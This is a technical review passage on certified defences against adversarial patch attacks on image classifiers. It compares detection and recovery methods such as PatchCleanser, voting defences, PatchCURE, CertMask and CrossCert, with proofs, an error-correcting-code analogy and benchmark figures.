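The other main route to certified recovery is to show the classifier only a small piece of the image at a time. The classifier labels each piece separately, and the system returns the label with the most votes. A patch can affect only the pieces it touches, so the attacker controls a limited number of votes.

Let n(j) be the number of votes for label j on the clean image, and let Δ be the largest number of pieces that any allowed patch can touch. The system certifies the image for recovery if

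n(y) > n(j) + 2Δ for every other label j.

The factor of two arises because each piece the patch touches can switch one vote from the true label to a rival, which shrinks the lead by two.

Suppose the pieces are vertical strips 19 pixels wide, one starting at each of the 224 pixel columns and wrapping around at the image edge. A 32-pixel patch touches 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips, so the true label has to lead by more than 100 votes out of 224. If only two labels receive votes, the clean result has to be at least 163 to 61. Narrower strips reduce the number of votes the attacker controls but give the classifier less of the image to work with.

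This limited view lowers accuracy even without an attack. In *MRCert*, Zhou and colleagues list three voting defences built on vision transformers. On ImageNet, their clean accuracy is 69.3% to 71.4%, and their certified recovery accuracy against a 32-pixel patch is 38.3% to 41.4%. For a patch of that size, PatchCleanser has a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified recovery accuracy of 62.1%.

Voting can also be slow. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports a slowdown of more than 200 times for the original version, De-randomized Smoothing, and more than ten times for later transformer versions. BagCert, which collects its votes from a single pass through a network, took only about 14 milliseconds per picture in the PatchCleanser comparison, but its clean accuracy was 45.3% and its certified accuracy 22.7%.

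A July 2025 extension of voting covers systems that return the k labels with the most votes, and certifies that the true label stays among them. To push the true label out, an attacker must raise k other labels above it, dividing the votes they control among those labels. The true label can therefore be certified with a smaller lead than the pairwise condition requires.

### Training the classifier on masked images

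Two-mask correctness depends on how well the base classifier recognises partly hidden objects, which varies greatly between images. Xiang and colleagues found that large objects were generally easier to certify than small ones, which a patch may cover entirely. Certified accuracy was 100% for some ImageNet classes, including hamsters and African hunting dogs, but only 4% for others, such as Appenzeller dogs and screens. Certified accuracy also fell as the patch grew, to 46.1% for a 64 by 64 patch and 20.5% for a 112 by 112 patch, which is half the width of the picture.

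Developers can improve these figures by training on masked pictures. The PatchCleanser recipe uses Cutout, which blanks out two randomly placed squares of 128 by 128 pixels in each 224 by 224 training image. The algorithm and the certification check stay the same. Xiang and colleagues measured the effect with patches of 2% of the pixels on ImageNet and 2.4% on the other datasets:

| Dataset and network | Certified accuracy for recovery, ordinary training | Certified accuracy for recovery, Cutout training |
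|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 41.6% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 39.4% | 78.8% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers), ResNet | 0.9% | 65.3% |

On the house numbers, clean accuracy hardly changed, from 96.6% without Cutout to 96.9% with it, so it gave no sign of this difference.

*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposed Greedy Cutout, which looks for the masks that most degrade the classifier's predictions instead of using random squares. For each training picture, it finds the mask that causes the highest loss in each of two masking rounds, then trains the classifier on the picture with both masks applied. A variant begins its search with the nine larger masks of a 3 by 3 grid. Lyu and colleagues quote its result on ImageNet as 82.4%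 clean and 64.9% certified accuracy against a 2% patch. That is 2.8 points higher in certified accuracy and 1.5 points lower in clean accuracy than PatchCleanser's vision transformer. The search adds many classifier runs to every training step.

Masked training matters even more for traffic signs, because a small symbol in the middle often determines the class. Saxena and colleagues tested this on 2,000 signs from GTSRB, with a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels. In a small network with ordinary training, a mask at the border gave an error rate of about 3%, but each of the four central masks gave 50% to 59%. Speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same when the digits are hidden, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test received a certificate.

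Saxena and colleagues then trained on pairs of masks from the defence's own set, drawing one mask in each pair from the centre of the grid more often than chance would. For a ResNet-50, certified accuracy rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. They also attacked the signs with real patches optimised against the undefended network. PatchCleanser with ordinary training labelled 74.6% of the patched signs correctly, slightly fewer than the undefended network's 76.6%. With the new training, it labelled 85.7% correctly.

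The comparison network had no masked training, although PatchCleanser's own recipe includes Cutout. The experiment is good evidence that a sign classifier needs masked training, but it does not show whether training with the defence's own masks works better than training with Cutout's random squares. Saxena and colleagues trained each network once and used only digital patches.

### Masking features to save time

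PatchCleanser runs the whole network again for every masked copy. PatchCURE, the 2023 framework by Xiang, Wu and colleagues, splits the network at a chosen layer, runs the early part once, and applies double masking to the resulting features, so only the layers after the split process each masked copy.

This requires a change to the early layers. In an ordinary vision transformer, attention can spread the effect of a small patch to all the features, and no mask can then remove the damage. PatchCURE restricts attention to small groups of tiles, so that each feature depends on a limited window of the picture, as in PatchGuard++. With a patch p pixels wide, windows r pixels wide and a distance of s pixels between neighbouring windows, the patch can corrupt at most

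(p + r − 1) / s, rounded up,

features along one axis. Suppose tiles of 16 by 16 pixels exchange information only within their own column. A 32-pixel patch can then corrupt (32 + 16 − 1) / 16, or 3 after rounding up, of the 14 columns. A mask three columns wide can hide all the corrupted features, and the proof goes through as before, with features in place of pixels.

The choice of layer sets the balance between speed and accuracy. Splitting before the first layer gives PatchCleanser itself, while splitting after the last leaves only an averaging step and a simple linear classifier to repeat, so processing dozens of masked copies adds little computation. Xiang, Wu and colleagues report that the fastest versions run at about the speed of an undefended transformer and certify at least 18 percentage points more ImageNet images than earlier defences of similar speed. The restricted windows reduce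 accuracy somewhat. Against a 32-pixel patch, Zhou and colleagues measured 81.4% clean accuracy and 53.4% certified accuracy for a PatchCURE model of this kind, the latter 8.7 points below PatchCleanser's.

### CertMask's single round

CertMask, which Lyu and colleagues proposed in November 2025, drops the second round of masking. They report 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser, with a running time that grows only in proportion to the number of masks. Their paper does not show that this certification guarantees recovery, and the saving in time is doubtful.

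CertMask uses enough overlapping masks to hide every allowed patch at least k times, with k = 6 in the main experiments. If all the masked copies receive the same label, CertMask returns that label. If they disagree and one label appears exactly k times, it returns that one, on the reasoning that it comes from the k copies in which the patch is hidden. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

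The paper's four theorems concern the number and position of the masks. None of them proves that the returned label is correct, and the paper never states what check it uses to count an image as certified. The version Lyu and colleagues published in March 2026 adds no such proof.

The rule as printed can return a wrong label on an image that the classifier labels correctly under every single mask. If k = 1 and only mask A hides the patch in the earlier four-mask example, the attacker can change the label under D to "100" and leave the other three at "50". Exactly one copy then has the label "100", so the rule returns "100". With k = 6, the attacker needs to change exactly six of the copies in which the patch is visible. A proof of recovery has to account for such an attacker.

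The reported 75.5% may be the share of pictures labeled correctly whichever single mask is applied, which is the condition for certified detection. That figure is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for detection with the same type of network. Until there is a proof of recovery, developers should not compare the 75.5% with PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

The claim about speed does not account for the number of masks CertMask needs. For a 2% patch it uses masks 48 pixels wide, which leaves 16 pixels of slack around a 32-pixel patch. The paper's formula then requires (3 × 224 / 16) × (2 × 224 / 16) = 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks to hide each patch three times horizontally and twice vertically. PatchCleanser runs the classifier 36 times when the first-round predictions agree and needs at most 666 distinct runs when they do not. Lyu and colleagues give no running times.

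## Why returning the correct label is harder than flagging an attack

With the same classifier and masks, the plain one-mask detector can certify every image that double masking can. Double masking's certificate requires the classifier to predict the true label under every pair of masks. Those pairs include each mask paired with itself, so the classifier must also predict the true label under each mask alone, which is the condition for the detector's certificate.

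The detector also uses the label of the unmasked picture, which double masking ignores, and Huang and colleagues include that label in their certification check. If the classifier mislabels the whole picture but labels every masked copy correctly, double masking returns the true label and the detector raises an alert. The detection certificate is still valid, but the image does not count towards certified accuracy. Such images are very rare, and the ImageNet test described earlier found only one.

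A recovery certificate also implies a detection certificate for systems that do not use masks. If a system returns the true label under every allowed patch, it never has a wrong label to flag, so it is a certified detector for that image even if it never raises an alert.

### A picture that only the detector can protect

The converse is false, because a picture can have one-mask agreement without two-mask correctness. Suppose the defender has three masks, A, B and C, and a clean picture of a stop sign. The classifier returns "stop" under each single mask, but returns "yield" under A and B together because they hide too much of the sign.

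An attacker places a patch that A hides completely but that stays visible under B, C, or both together. The attacker designs the patch so that the classifier returns "yield" whenever the patch is visible.

| Masks applied | Label of the clean picture | Label of the patched picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | stop | yield |
| A | stop | stop |
| B | stop | yield |
| C | stop | yield |
| A and B | yield | yield |
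| A and C | stop | stop |
| B and C | stop | yield |

The detector alerts because the whole picture is labeled "yield" but the copy with mask A is labeled "stop". Double masking finds a majority for "yield" and then tests A, the one mask that gives a different label, by adding a second mask. The copy with both A and B is labeled "yield", so the second round is not unanimous, and the algorithm discards A and returns "yield". Challenger masking also returns "yield", because A loses its contest with B.

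If the patch had instead made the classifier return "speed limit 80" under B and C, double masking would still have discarded A and returned "speed limit 80". With a single wrong pair, double masking can therefore return any label the attacker can make the classifier produce. Zhou and colleagues prove a tighter limit in *CrossCert*, which builds a detector out of recovery defences. If its masking defence returns a wrong label without a warning, the classifier must already give the clean picture that label under one or two masks that cover the patch.

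A better rule for combining the labels would not solve the problem. If the classifier labels a clean yield sign "yield" under every mask and every pair of masks, and an attacker adds a patch that only B hides, the attacker can influence the labels of the whole picture and of the copies under A, under C, and under A with C. If the attacker sets these to "yield", "stop", "yield" and "stop", in that order, all seven labels match the right-hand column of the table. A rule that uses only these labels must then give the same answer for both signs. To be right about the stop sign it would have to return "stop", which would mislabel the yield sign that double masking would have certified.

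### One attacked picture with two possible originals

A similar argument applies to every recovery method, including those that use all the pixels. Suppose two clean pictures are identical except for the number on a sign, "35" in one and "80" in the other, and a patch can cover one digit. An attacker can turn the "35" into "85" by painting an 8 over the 3, or turn the "80" into "85" by painting a 5 over the 0. The two attacked pictures are identical.

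To recover from both attacks, a system would have to return both "35" and "80" for the same pixels. This is impossible with any amount of computation or training data, so a system can certify at most one of the two originals for recovery. A detector can protect both by alerting on "85" but not on "35" or "80".

Detection has the same problem only when two clean pictures differ in a single region. For example, an attacker can turn "30" into "80" by repainting one digit, and the result may be identical to a genuine picture of "80". A detector that certifies the picture of "30" must either alert on the altered picture or label it "30", so it cannot label the genuine "80" correctly without raising an alert.

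For a collection of clean pictures with known labels, these conditions are exact if computation is free:

- A recovery system can certify all of them if and only if no two pictures with different labels differ only within two allowed patch regions.
- A detector can certify all of them, while staying silent and correct on each, if and only if no two pictures with different labels differ only within one allowed patch region.

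When the recovery condition holds, every attacked picture has only one possible true label, which the system can look up. The detector can alert on every picture outside the collection if the detection condition holds.

This argument limits what a system can guarantee across all the images it might receive, including ones that differ only in a small object or a few digits. It gives no useful upper bound on certified accuracy for ImageNet, because two photographs in a test set are almost never identical outside two small squares.

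Recovery is harder than detection because the defender doesn't know where the patch is. If the defender knew that the attacker could alter only the first digit, "85" could have come from "35" but not from "80". The conditions for detection and recovery would then be the same, and the defender could ignore the first digit.

### The same factor of two in error-correcting codes

Engineers who send data over noisy channels face the same problem. They transmit only certain strings, called codewords, so that the receiver can detect errors. If the codewords are 00 and 11 and one bit flips, the receiver may get 01. This is not a codeword, so the receiver can detect the error, but it can't tell which codeword was sent. If the codewords are 000 and 111, a single flip in 000 gives a string such as 010, which is closer to 000 than to 111, so the receiver can correct it.

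A code can detect t errors only if any two codewords differ in at least t + 1 positions, and it can correct t errors only if they differ in at least 2t + 1. For patches, the corresponding distance is the number of patches needed to turn one clean picture into another with a different label. This number must be greater than K to detect K patches and greater than 2K to recover from them. Recovering from one patch therefore requires the same separation between clean pictures as detecting two.

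The factor of two also appears in voting defences. In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) studied models that label each pixel of a picture. For recovery, their method takes K differently masked copies of the picture and returns the most common label for each pixel. If all K labels agree on the clean picture and a patch can affect at most T copies, at least K − T votes stay correct. These are certain to outnumber the changed votes if K is at least 2T + 1. Detection needs only one copy that the patch doesn't affect.

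Recovery requires hiding much more of the picture than detection does. For recovery, Yatsura and colleagues use at least five copies of the picture and make each part visible in only one of them. With five copies, each shows about a fifth of the picture, and another network has to fill in the rest before the model can label it. For detection, each copy hides only one strip.

A simple majority vote could not replace double masking's second round, because outvoting the 35 labels that an attacker may control would take at least 71 labels in total, not 36.

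### Why K patches require 2K masks

Xiang and colleagues extend double masking to K patches by replacing each single mask with a combination of K masks. Certified recovery therefore requires the classifier to predict the true label under every combination of 2K masks, while certified detection requires this only for every combination of K. In *MRCert*, Zhou and colleagues give the same counts for two patches, with two masks for detection and four for recovery.

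A single check of two-mask correctness can thus support two certificates. It certifies recovery from one patch when the defense uses double masking. It also certifies detection of two patches when a detector compares the unmasked picture with every two-mask copy, because some pair of masks hides both patches.

This suggests a better way to detect two patches than the one in *ViP*, which hides both under one large window. For patches of up to 33 pixels, that window covers 10 by 10 of the picture's 14 by 14 tiles, or 51% of its area, and *ViP* certified 33.3% of ImageNet images. Two of PatchCleanser's 64-pixel masks hide at most 16% of the picture. PatchCleanser's vision transformer had two-mask correctness on about 60% of ImageNet images for patches of up to 32 pixels, and nearly all of these images should also qualify for two-patch detection. The comparison is not exact because the networks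 differ, and checking pairs of masks takes up to 666 masked copies instead of 196.

Recovery from two patches is much harder than from one, since four 64-pixel masks can hide a third of the picture. In the *MRCert* experiments on a single network, a PatchCURE vision transformer, 63.5% of ImageNet images met the two-mask condition for 16-pixel patches and 38.7% met the four-mask condition. For 32-pixel patches, the figures were 53.4% and 15.6%. Zhou and colleagues needed the four-mask condition for a different guarantee, but they note that it is equivalent to PatchCURE's condition for two patches.

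The choice of network also affects certified recovery accuracy. In the PatchCURE paper, Xiang and colleagues report 34.9% against two 32-pixel patches, using a transformer with a different window shape and 72.0% clean accuracy. The number of classes matters too. On ImageNette, an easier ten-class subset of ImageNet, PatchCleanser certified 95.6% of 500 images against one 2% square and 89.2% against two 1% squares, a drop of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 17.4 points on ImageNet.

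### Tramèr's reduction from detection to classification

The comparison with codes also leads to a general theorem. Tramèr showed how to turn any robust detector into a robust classifier that tolerates attacks half as large, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022, first posted in 2021).

Let d be a measure of the distance between two pictures. Suppose a detector is silent and correct on a clean picture x, and either alerts or returns the true label y on every picture within distance ε of x. The new classifier receives a picture x′ that may have moved by up to ε/2, and works as follows:

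1. Run the detector on x′. If it is silent, return its label.
2. If it alerts, search all pictures within ε/2 of x′ for one on which the detector is silent, and return that picture's label. If there is none, guess.

If the detector is silent on x′, its label must be y. If it alerts, the search will succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector is silent on x. The search may find some other picture z instead, but

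d(x, z) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, z) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so the detector's label for z is also y.

The proof requires that the detector not flag the clean picture. If the detector flags everything, the classifier has no unflagged picture to find. HiCert's extra certificates do not help either, because they cover pictures that HiCert flags even when clean.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that one can turn a classifier robust at distance ε/2 into a detector robust at distance ε. The detector alerts whenever some image within ε/2 of the input receives a different label. Checking this also requires an exhaustive search.

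#### Whether the theorem covers patches

The first theorem works for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. The usual measures of faint changes to a whole picture satisfy it, but Tramèr points out that patch size does not. Two patches in opposite corners can each be small, but a single patch that covers both must be almost as large as the picture. A detector for one 32-pixel patch therefore does not yield a classifier that can recover from one 16-pixel patch.

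Counting patches of a fixed maximum size gives a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality: if one patch turns x into x′ and another turns x′ into z, then two patches are enough to turn x into z. By the theorem, a detector for two patches therefore yields a recovery system for one, just as a code that detects two errors can correct one. The certified detectors in common use handle only one patch, so the theorem gives no recovery guarantee for them, since half a patch has no meaning under this distance.

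#### What the search leaves open

The classifier in the theorem is far too slow to run. For a 32-pixel patch in a colour picture with 256 levels per channel, it would have to search 37,249 positions and about 10^7,398 ways to fill each one. The theorem therefore does not prove that recovery is practical whenever two-patch detection is practical.

Double masking makes the search manageable by trying 36 masked copies instead of every possible filling. Its second round in effect runs the one-mask detector on a masked copy. If the detector would raise no alert on a copy whose label differs from the majority, double masking returns that copy's label. This requires the classifier to label the masked copies correctly, as well as the original picture. Other defences might shorten the search in other ways, and the theorem does not establish how good those could be.

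Tramèr used the theorem mainly to check whether published claims were plausible. For 12 of 14 detectors of faint changes, the reported results implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One detector's reported 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9 implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had not been tested against attackers who adapted to the detector, and stronger attacks later broke several of them.

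Tramèr argues that such claims deserve suspicion even though the implied classifier is slow, because robustness seems to be limited more by a lack of training data than by a lack of computation. The argument is weaker for certified defences. With unlimited computation, a developer could certify any robust classifier by testing every possible attack, so a slow classifier with excellent certificates would not be surprising. The certified results Tramèr compared still roughly matched the predicted factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had 39% certified accuracy against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and a separate detector had 37% against changes of up to 8/255. These results concern faint changes, so they are not evidence about patches.

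### When the patch can hide the object

Small objects are the clearest case in which recovery can be impossible. Xiang and colleagues show ImageNet photographs in which a 32-pixel square covers the whole object. Suppose one photograph shows a bird against the sky, another shows a kite against the same sky, and a patch can cover either. If the attacker covers each object with the same grey square, the two photographs become identical, so neither shows which object was there.

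Huang and colleagues give this as one reason to prefer detection. They tested the effect of object size by shrinking CIFAR-10 pictures and padding them back to 32 by 32 pixels, then certifying them against a 5 by 5 patch. They compared PatchCensor with two recovery defences, De-randomized Smoothing and PatchGuard. PatchGuard combines evidence from small windows of the picture.

| Width of the shrunken picture | PatchCensor, certified for detection | PatchGuard, certified for recovery | De-randomized Smoothing, certified for recovery |
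|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels (original) | 88.9% | 53.2% | 51.9% |
| 26 pixels | 80.4% | 38.2% | 35.9% |
| 20 pixels | 66.6% | 10.8% | 1.0% |

Recovery may still have been possible here, even though both recovery defences failed. A 5 by 5 patch covers 6% of a 20 by 20 picture, so most of the object stays visible. Both defences rely on small pieces of the picture, and after the picture is shrunk, many of those pieces contain mostly padding. The experiment did not include double masking, which keeps most of the picture in view.

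Detection also becomes difficult when a patch can hide the whole object. The attacker can replace the bird with the kite and produce a picture identical to a genuine photograph of the kite. A detector that protects the bird photograph must then either alert on the genuine kite photograph or mislabel it. The detector can at least alert, whereas a recovery system has to return a label. HiCert, for example, can certify the bird photograph if the classifier has low confidence when a mask hides the bird, although it will then flag the clean photograph as well.

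A recovery system can still certify some pictures of this kind if the background is enough for the classifier to return the correct label. For example, if the classifier returns "kite" for an empty sky, double masking could certify the kite photograph for recovery. The system would then still return "kite" with the same grey square over the bird.

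## Comparing certified accuracy between detection and recovery

With the same classifier and masks, a one-mask detector certifies almost every picture that double masking certifies, and some others too. The size of this advantage varies widely depending on which published figures are compared. For ImageNet and a 2% patch, recovery looks 7 percentage points better than detection if PatchCleanser (62.1%, 2022) is compared with ScaleCert (55.4%, 2021), but 44 points worse if a voting defence (38.3%, 2022) is compared with HiCert (82.0%, 2025). In the most closely matched comparisons, detection is 5 to 12 points ahead. In one of these, the lead disappears when the two systems must be equally accurate on clean pictures, with alerts counted as errors.

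### How to measure the gap

A fair comparison uses the same classifier, training, masks, patch size and test images for detection and recovery, with a stated rule for alerts on clean images. The certification check for double masking already produces nearly all the data needed. With the classifier's label for each unmasked image as well, a developer can count the images certified for detection, the images certified for recovery and the false alerts.

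The same labels also determine what double masking returns on the clean image, and so its clean accuracy. A paper on double masking could therefore report the matching detection figure without extra computation.

Where a paper gives only the recovery figure, a reader can treat it as a lower bound on detection with the same network and masks. Recovery can still score higher than detection when the networks differ, as in the published figures for traffic signs. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues ran the plain one-mask detector on a ResNet and certified 42.8% of GTSRB signs against a 16-pixel patch, about 0.5% of the picture. In 2026, Saxena and colleagues certified 60.0% for recovery, also with a ResNet, against a patch covering 2.4%. Recovery scored higher here only because Saxena and colleagues had trained their network on masked signs. A one-mask detector built on that network should also certify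 at least about 60%.

The number of test images also affects the comparison. For a certified accuracy near 62%, sampling error alone is about 4 points either way on 500 images, but only 0.4 points on the full 50,000-image ImageNet validation set. PatchCleanser (Xiang et al.) reports 68.2% certified accuracy against a 1% patch on a sample of 500 images and 66.4% on the full set. Sampling error alone could explain a 5-point gap between results on two different samples of 500.

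### Minority Reports and PatchCleanser with the same masks

Xiang and colleagues made the most direct comparison in 2022. They tested the recovery defense PatchCleanser and McCoyd and colleagues' detector, Minority Reports, on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image. Both defenses used vision transformers and the same mask set. The detector certified up to 74.3% of the images, depending on its threshold, and PatchCleanser certified 62.1%, so detection led by up to 12.2 points.

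At that setting the detector also alerts on many clean pictures. If it behaves like the plain one-mask detector there, it gives a correct label without an alert on about 74% of clean pictures. The undefended transformer labels 84.8% correctly, so the detector would withhold a correct label on roughly one picture in ten. PatchCleanser labels every picture, and 83.9% of its labels on clean pictures are correct.

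Xiang and colleagues also compared the two systems at equal clean accuracy. When they set the detector's threshold to give about 84% clean accuracy, both systems certified around 60% of the images. The threshold affects the detector's clean accuracy because an alert on a clean image counts as an error, as it did in the original Minority Reports paper.

Counting alerts as errors affects certificates only indirectly, by forcing the developer to choose a different threshold. To reach 84% clean accuracy, the detector must avoid raising alerts on nearly all the clean pictures that the classifier gets right, including those where some masked copy gets a wrong label. This requires ignoring weak disagreements, so an attack that causes only weak disagreement can also go undetected. Double masking usually still returns the correct label for clean pictures with a mislabeled masked copy, so it loses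 less than one percentage point of clean accuracy.

The 2025 results from Zhou and colleagues show the same trade-off in more detail. For the PatchGuard++ rule on a masked autoencoder, against a 2% patch, their breakdown of alerts makes it possible to recalculate clean accuracy with every alert counted as an error:

| Threshold | Clean accuracy, alerts counted as errors | Certified accuracy for detection |
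|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain one-mask detector) | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.4% |
| 0.6 | 80.0% | 57.0% |
| 0.7 | 81.2% | 51.5% |
| 0.8 | 82.0% | 42.4% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 gains 8.6 points of clean accuracy and loses 7.9 points of certified accuracy. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 gains 0.8 points of clean accuracy and loses 9.1 points of certified accuracy. PatchCleanser, with 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy, would beat every row from 0.5 down on both measures, but it used a different network, trained on masked images.

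In principle, detection can achieve at least the same certified accuracy as recovery at equal clean accuracy, because PatchCleanser counts as a detector that never alerts. If a thresholded detector does worse than PatchCleanser, its alert rule is the cause. Detection has an advantage only for developers who can accept some alerts on clean images. In the 2022 experiment, giving up roughly 10 points of clean accuracy raised certified accuracy by about 12 points.

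### CrossCert's two certificates

CrossCert (Zhou et al., 2024) gives detection and recovery certificates for one system on the same images. It runs two recovery defences on each image, a slightly modified PatchCleanser and a voting defence, and returns PatchCleanser's label. It raises an alert if the two defences return different labels, or if PatchCleanser falls back on the majority label because no mask passes the second round.

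To certify a clean picture for detection, CrossCert lists, for each defence, every patch position and the wrong labels that a patch there could make the defence return without a warning. If the two lists share no combination of position and label, no single patch can make both defences return the same wrong label, so any successful attack on PatchCleanser's label causes an alert. For example, suppose a patch in the top left corner of a stop sign could make PatchCleanser return "yield" but the voting defence return only "speed limit 80". The attacker could cause either error or both, but the two labels would still differ. For recovery, CrossCert uses PatchCleanser's usual certificate.

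The following figures are for a vision transformer. Clean accuracy ignores alerts.

| Test set and patch size | Clean accuracy | Certified for detection | Certified for recovery | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1% | 81.7% | 67.8% | 61.9% | 6.0 |
| ImageNet, 2% | 81.8% | 63.2% | 57.8% | 5.3 |
| ImageNet, 3% | 81.6% | 59.5% | 54.6% | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.4% | 92.8% | 84.0% | 78.4% | 5.6 |
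| CIFAR-100, 2.4% | 92.5% | 73.2% | 68.6% | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.4% | 99.0% | 96.1% | 94.0% | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 98.7% | 91.6% | 88.7% | 2.9 |

CIFAR-10 has the smallest gap in percentage points between certified detection and certified recovery, but also the smallest share of images without a certificate. With a patch covering 2.4% of the image, 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images have no detection certificate and 11.3% have no recovery certificate, about a third more. With a 2% patch on ImageNet, the shares are 36.9% and 42.2%, about a seventh more. The choice of guarantee therefore matters more on CIFAR-10 to someone concerned mainly with the images an attacker might still exploit.

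With a ResNet instead of the transformer, the ImageNet gaps were 5.2, 4.5 and 3.7 points for the three patch sizes. On CIFAR-100, the gap reached 11.8 points for the 0.4% patch. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their training settings caused that network's poor performance.

CrossCert probably understates the advantage of detection, because its detection certificate depends on a second, much weaker recovery defence. An earlier, simpler version of the system had the same recovery certificates on ImageNet with 2% patches but certified 61.1% for detection, a gap of 3.2 points. CrossCert gained another 2.1 points by analysing more carefully what an attacker could make each defence return. In the same study, Zhou and colleagues ran PatchCensor, a one-mask detector, on a transformer of the same design and certified 66.2% of ImageNet images. That is 8.4 points above CrossCert's 57.8% for recovery,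 though PatchCensor used smaller masks and a network without masked training.

The table also leaves out the false alerts that come with detection's 5.3-point lead, because the paper reports no false alert ratio. A rough minimum follows from *MRCert*, which lists the voting defence from CrossCert at 71.4% clean accuracy on ImageNet. If PatchCleanser labels 81.8% of clean pictures correctly and the voting defence only 71.4%, then on at least 10.4% of all clean pictures PatchCleanser is right and the voting defence disagrees. CrossCert flags each of these, so it would flag at least one in eight of the clean pictures it labels correctly.

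### Larger patches

All these comparisons use patches covering at most 3% of the image. For larger patches, the closest comparison is between two 2022 papers. Li and colleagues tested one-mask detection with masks up to 128 pixels wide, and Xiang and colleagues tested double masking on patches of various sizes, including some wider than half the image.

| Patch width on ImageNet | Detection, masked autoencoder | Detection, original vision transformer | Recovery, vision transformer with masked training |
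|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels (2%) | 74.6% | 67.2% | 62.1% |
| 64 pixels (8%) | 67.2% | 56.4% | 46.1% |
| 112 pixels (25%) | 53.4% | 37.1% | 20.5% |

The gap widens as the patch grows, whichever detection network is used. With the original vision transformer as the detector, it increases from 5.1 points to 10.3 and then 16.6, even though only the recovery network had masked training. Differences in mask size don't explain the trend, because the two methods' masks are closer in width for larger patches. The detector's masks are 48 pixels wide and PatchCleanser's are 64 for a 32-pixel patch, but they are 128 and 130 for a 112-pixel patch. The more likely cause is PatchCleanser's second mask, since two 130-pixel masks can together hide 65% of the image, while one hides about a third.

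CrossCert's gap between detection and recovery narrows slightly as patches grow from 1% to 3%, but that range is small, and its voting defence also weakens with patch size. For patches of 8% or more, detection appears to have a larger advantage than it does at the usual 2% benchmark.

The assumed patch size matters when the defender is unsure how large a patch to expect. Xiang and colleagues found that overestimating the patch area hardly affects PatchCleanser's clean accuracy but steadily lowers its certified accuracy. A developer who wants protection against 64-pixel patches should compare the figures for that size, even if most attackers would use smaller patches.

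### Comparisons that mislead

*ViP*, the 2022 paper by Li and colleagues, reports 74.6% certified accuracy for detection and up to 41.4% for recovery. Both figures are for ImageNet with a 2% patch and a masked autoencoder of the same size, but the detection figure comes from masking and the recovery figure from voting. The classifier receives 95% of the picture for detection (all but 9 of its 196 tiles) but only 8% at a time for recovery (a strip 19 pixels wide). Most of the 33-point gap reflects this difference, since recovery by double masking reached 62.1% in the same year with an ordinary vision transformer.

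Li and colleagues left PatchCleanser out of their recovery comparison because it requires the maximum patch size in advance. A voting defence does not use the patch size when it labels a picture, so they could train one network and certify it against several sizes, with a certified accuracy of 46.0% for 24 pixels, 41.4% for 32 and 36.7% for 40. However, their detector also requires the patch size in advance to choose its masks, which gives it information that the voting defence does not have in their comparison.

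In 2021, before double masking, the gap between detection and recovery looked almost as large. ScaleCert, whose guarantee is weaker and non-deterministic, reported 55.4% for detection, while PatchGuard, the best earlier recovery method in the PatchCleanser paper's comparison, reached 26.0%. Within about a year, PatchCleanser raised the recovery figure by 36 points, which put it above ScaleCert's result for detection. Much of the 2021 gap was therefore due to the methods available at the time.

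Certified accuracy can differ as much between two versions of the same defence as between detection and recovery. *ViP* and the 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues both tested the plain agreement rule on a masked autoencoder with a 2% patch. One reported 74.6% and the other 69.3%. The mask sets differed (144 masks of 48 pixels in *ViP*, 36 masks of 64 pixels in the later study), and the training may have differed too. For recovery, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% in its own paper and 57.8% in CrossCert, although both used the same type of transformer and the same certification algorithm. A gap of about 5 points between papers could therefore come entirely from implementation.

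Patch sizes can also mislead when the masks follow a grid. PatchCensor and *ViP* hide whole tiles, and a 24-pixel patch can touch as many tiles as a 32-pixel one, so the detector uses the same masks and certifies the same images for both. In the 2024 tests, PatchCensor's result was the same at patch sizes of 1% and 2%, so CrossCert looked 1.6 points better at 1% and 3.1 points worse at 2%. A comparison at 33 pixels would suit tile masks, because a 34-pixel patch would require the next mask size up.

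#### The same name for different things

Papers use "clean accuracy" and "certified accuracy" for different quantities. Zhou and colleagues warned in 2024 that Minority Reports, PatchGuard++ and ScaleCert leave out clean images with alerts from these figures, while PatchCensor and *ViP* do not. Zhou and colleagues still list all the results in the same columns of their own tables. ScaleCert's clean accuracy of 58.5% at 2% therefore looks 25 points worse than *ViP*'s 83.7%. If alerts counted as errors for *ViP* too, its clean accuracy would fall to 74.6%.

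PatchCensor's own results need similar care. Zhou and colleagues noted in 2025 that two main tables in its published version use different metrics under the same names, so they took their figures from a later version that corrected this. They also found that PatchCensor's main results for GTSRB conflicted with its detailed ones, and used the detailed ones. Copying figures can also introduce mistakes. Their 2025 paper lists CrossCert at 64.8% for detection on ImageNet at 2%, but the figure in the CrossCert paper is 63.15%.

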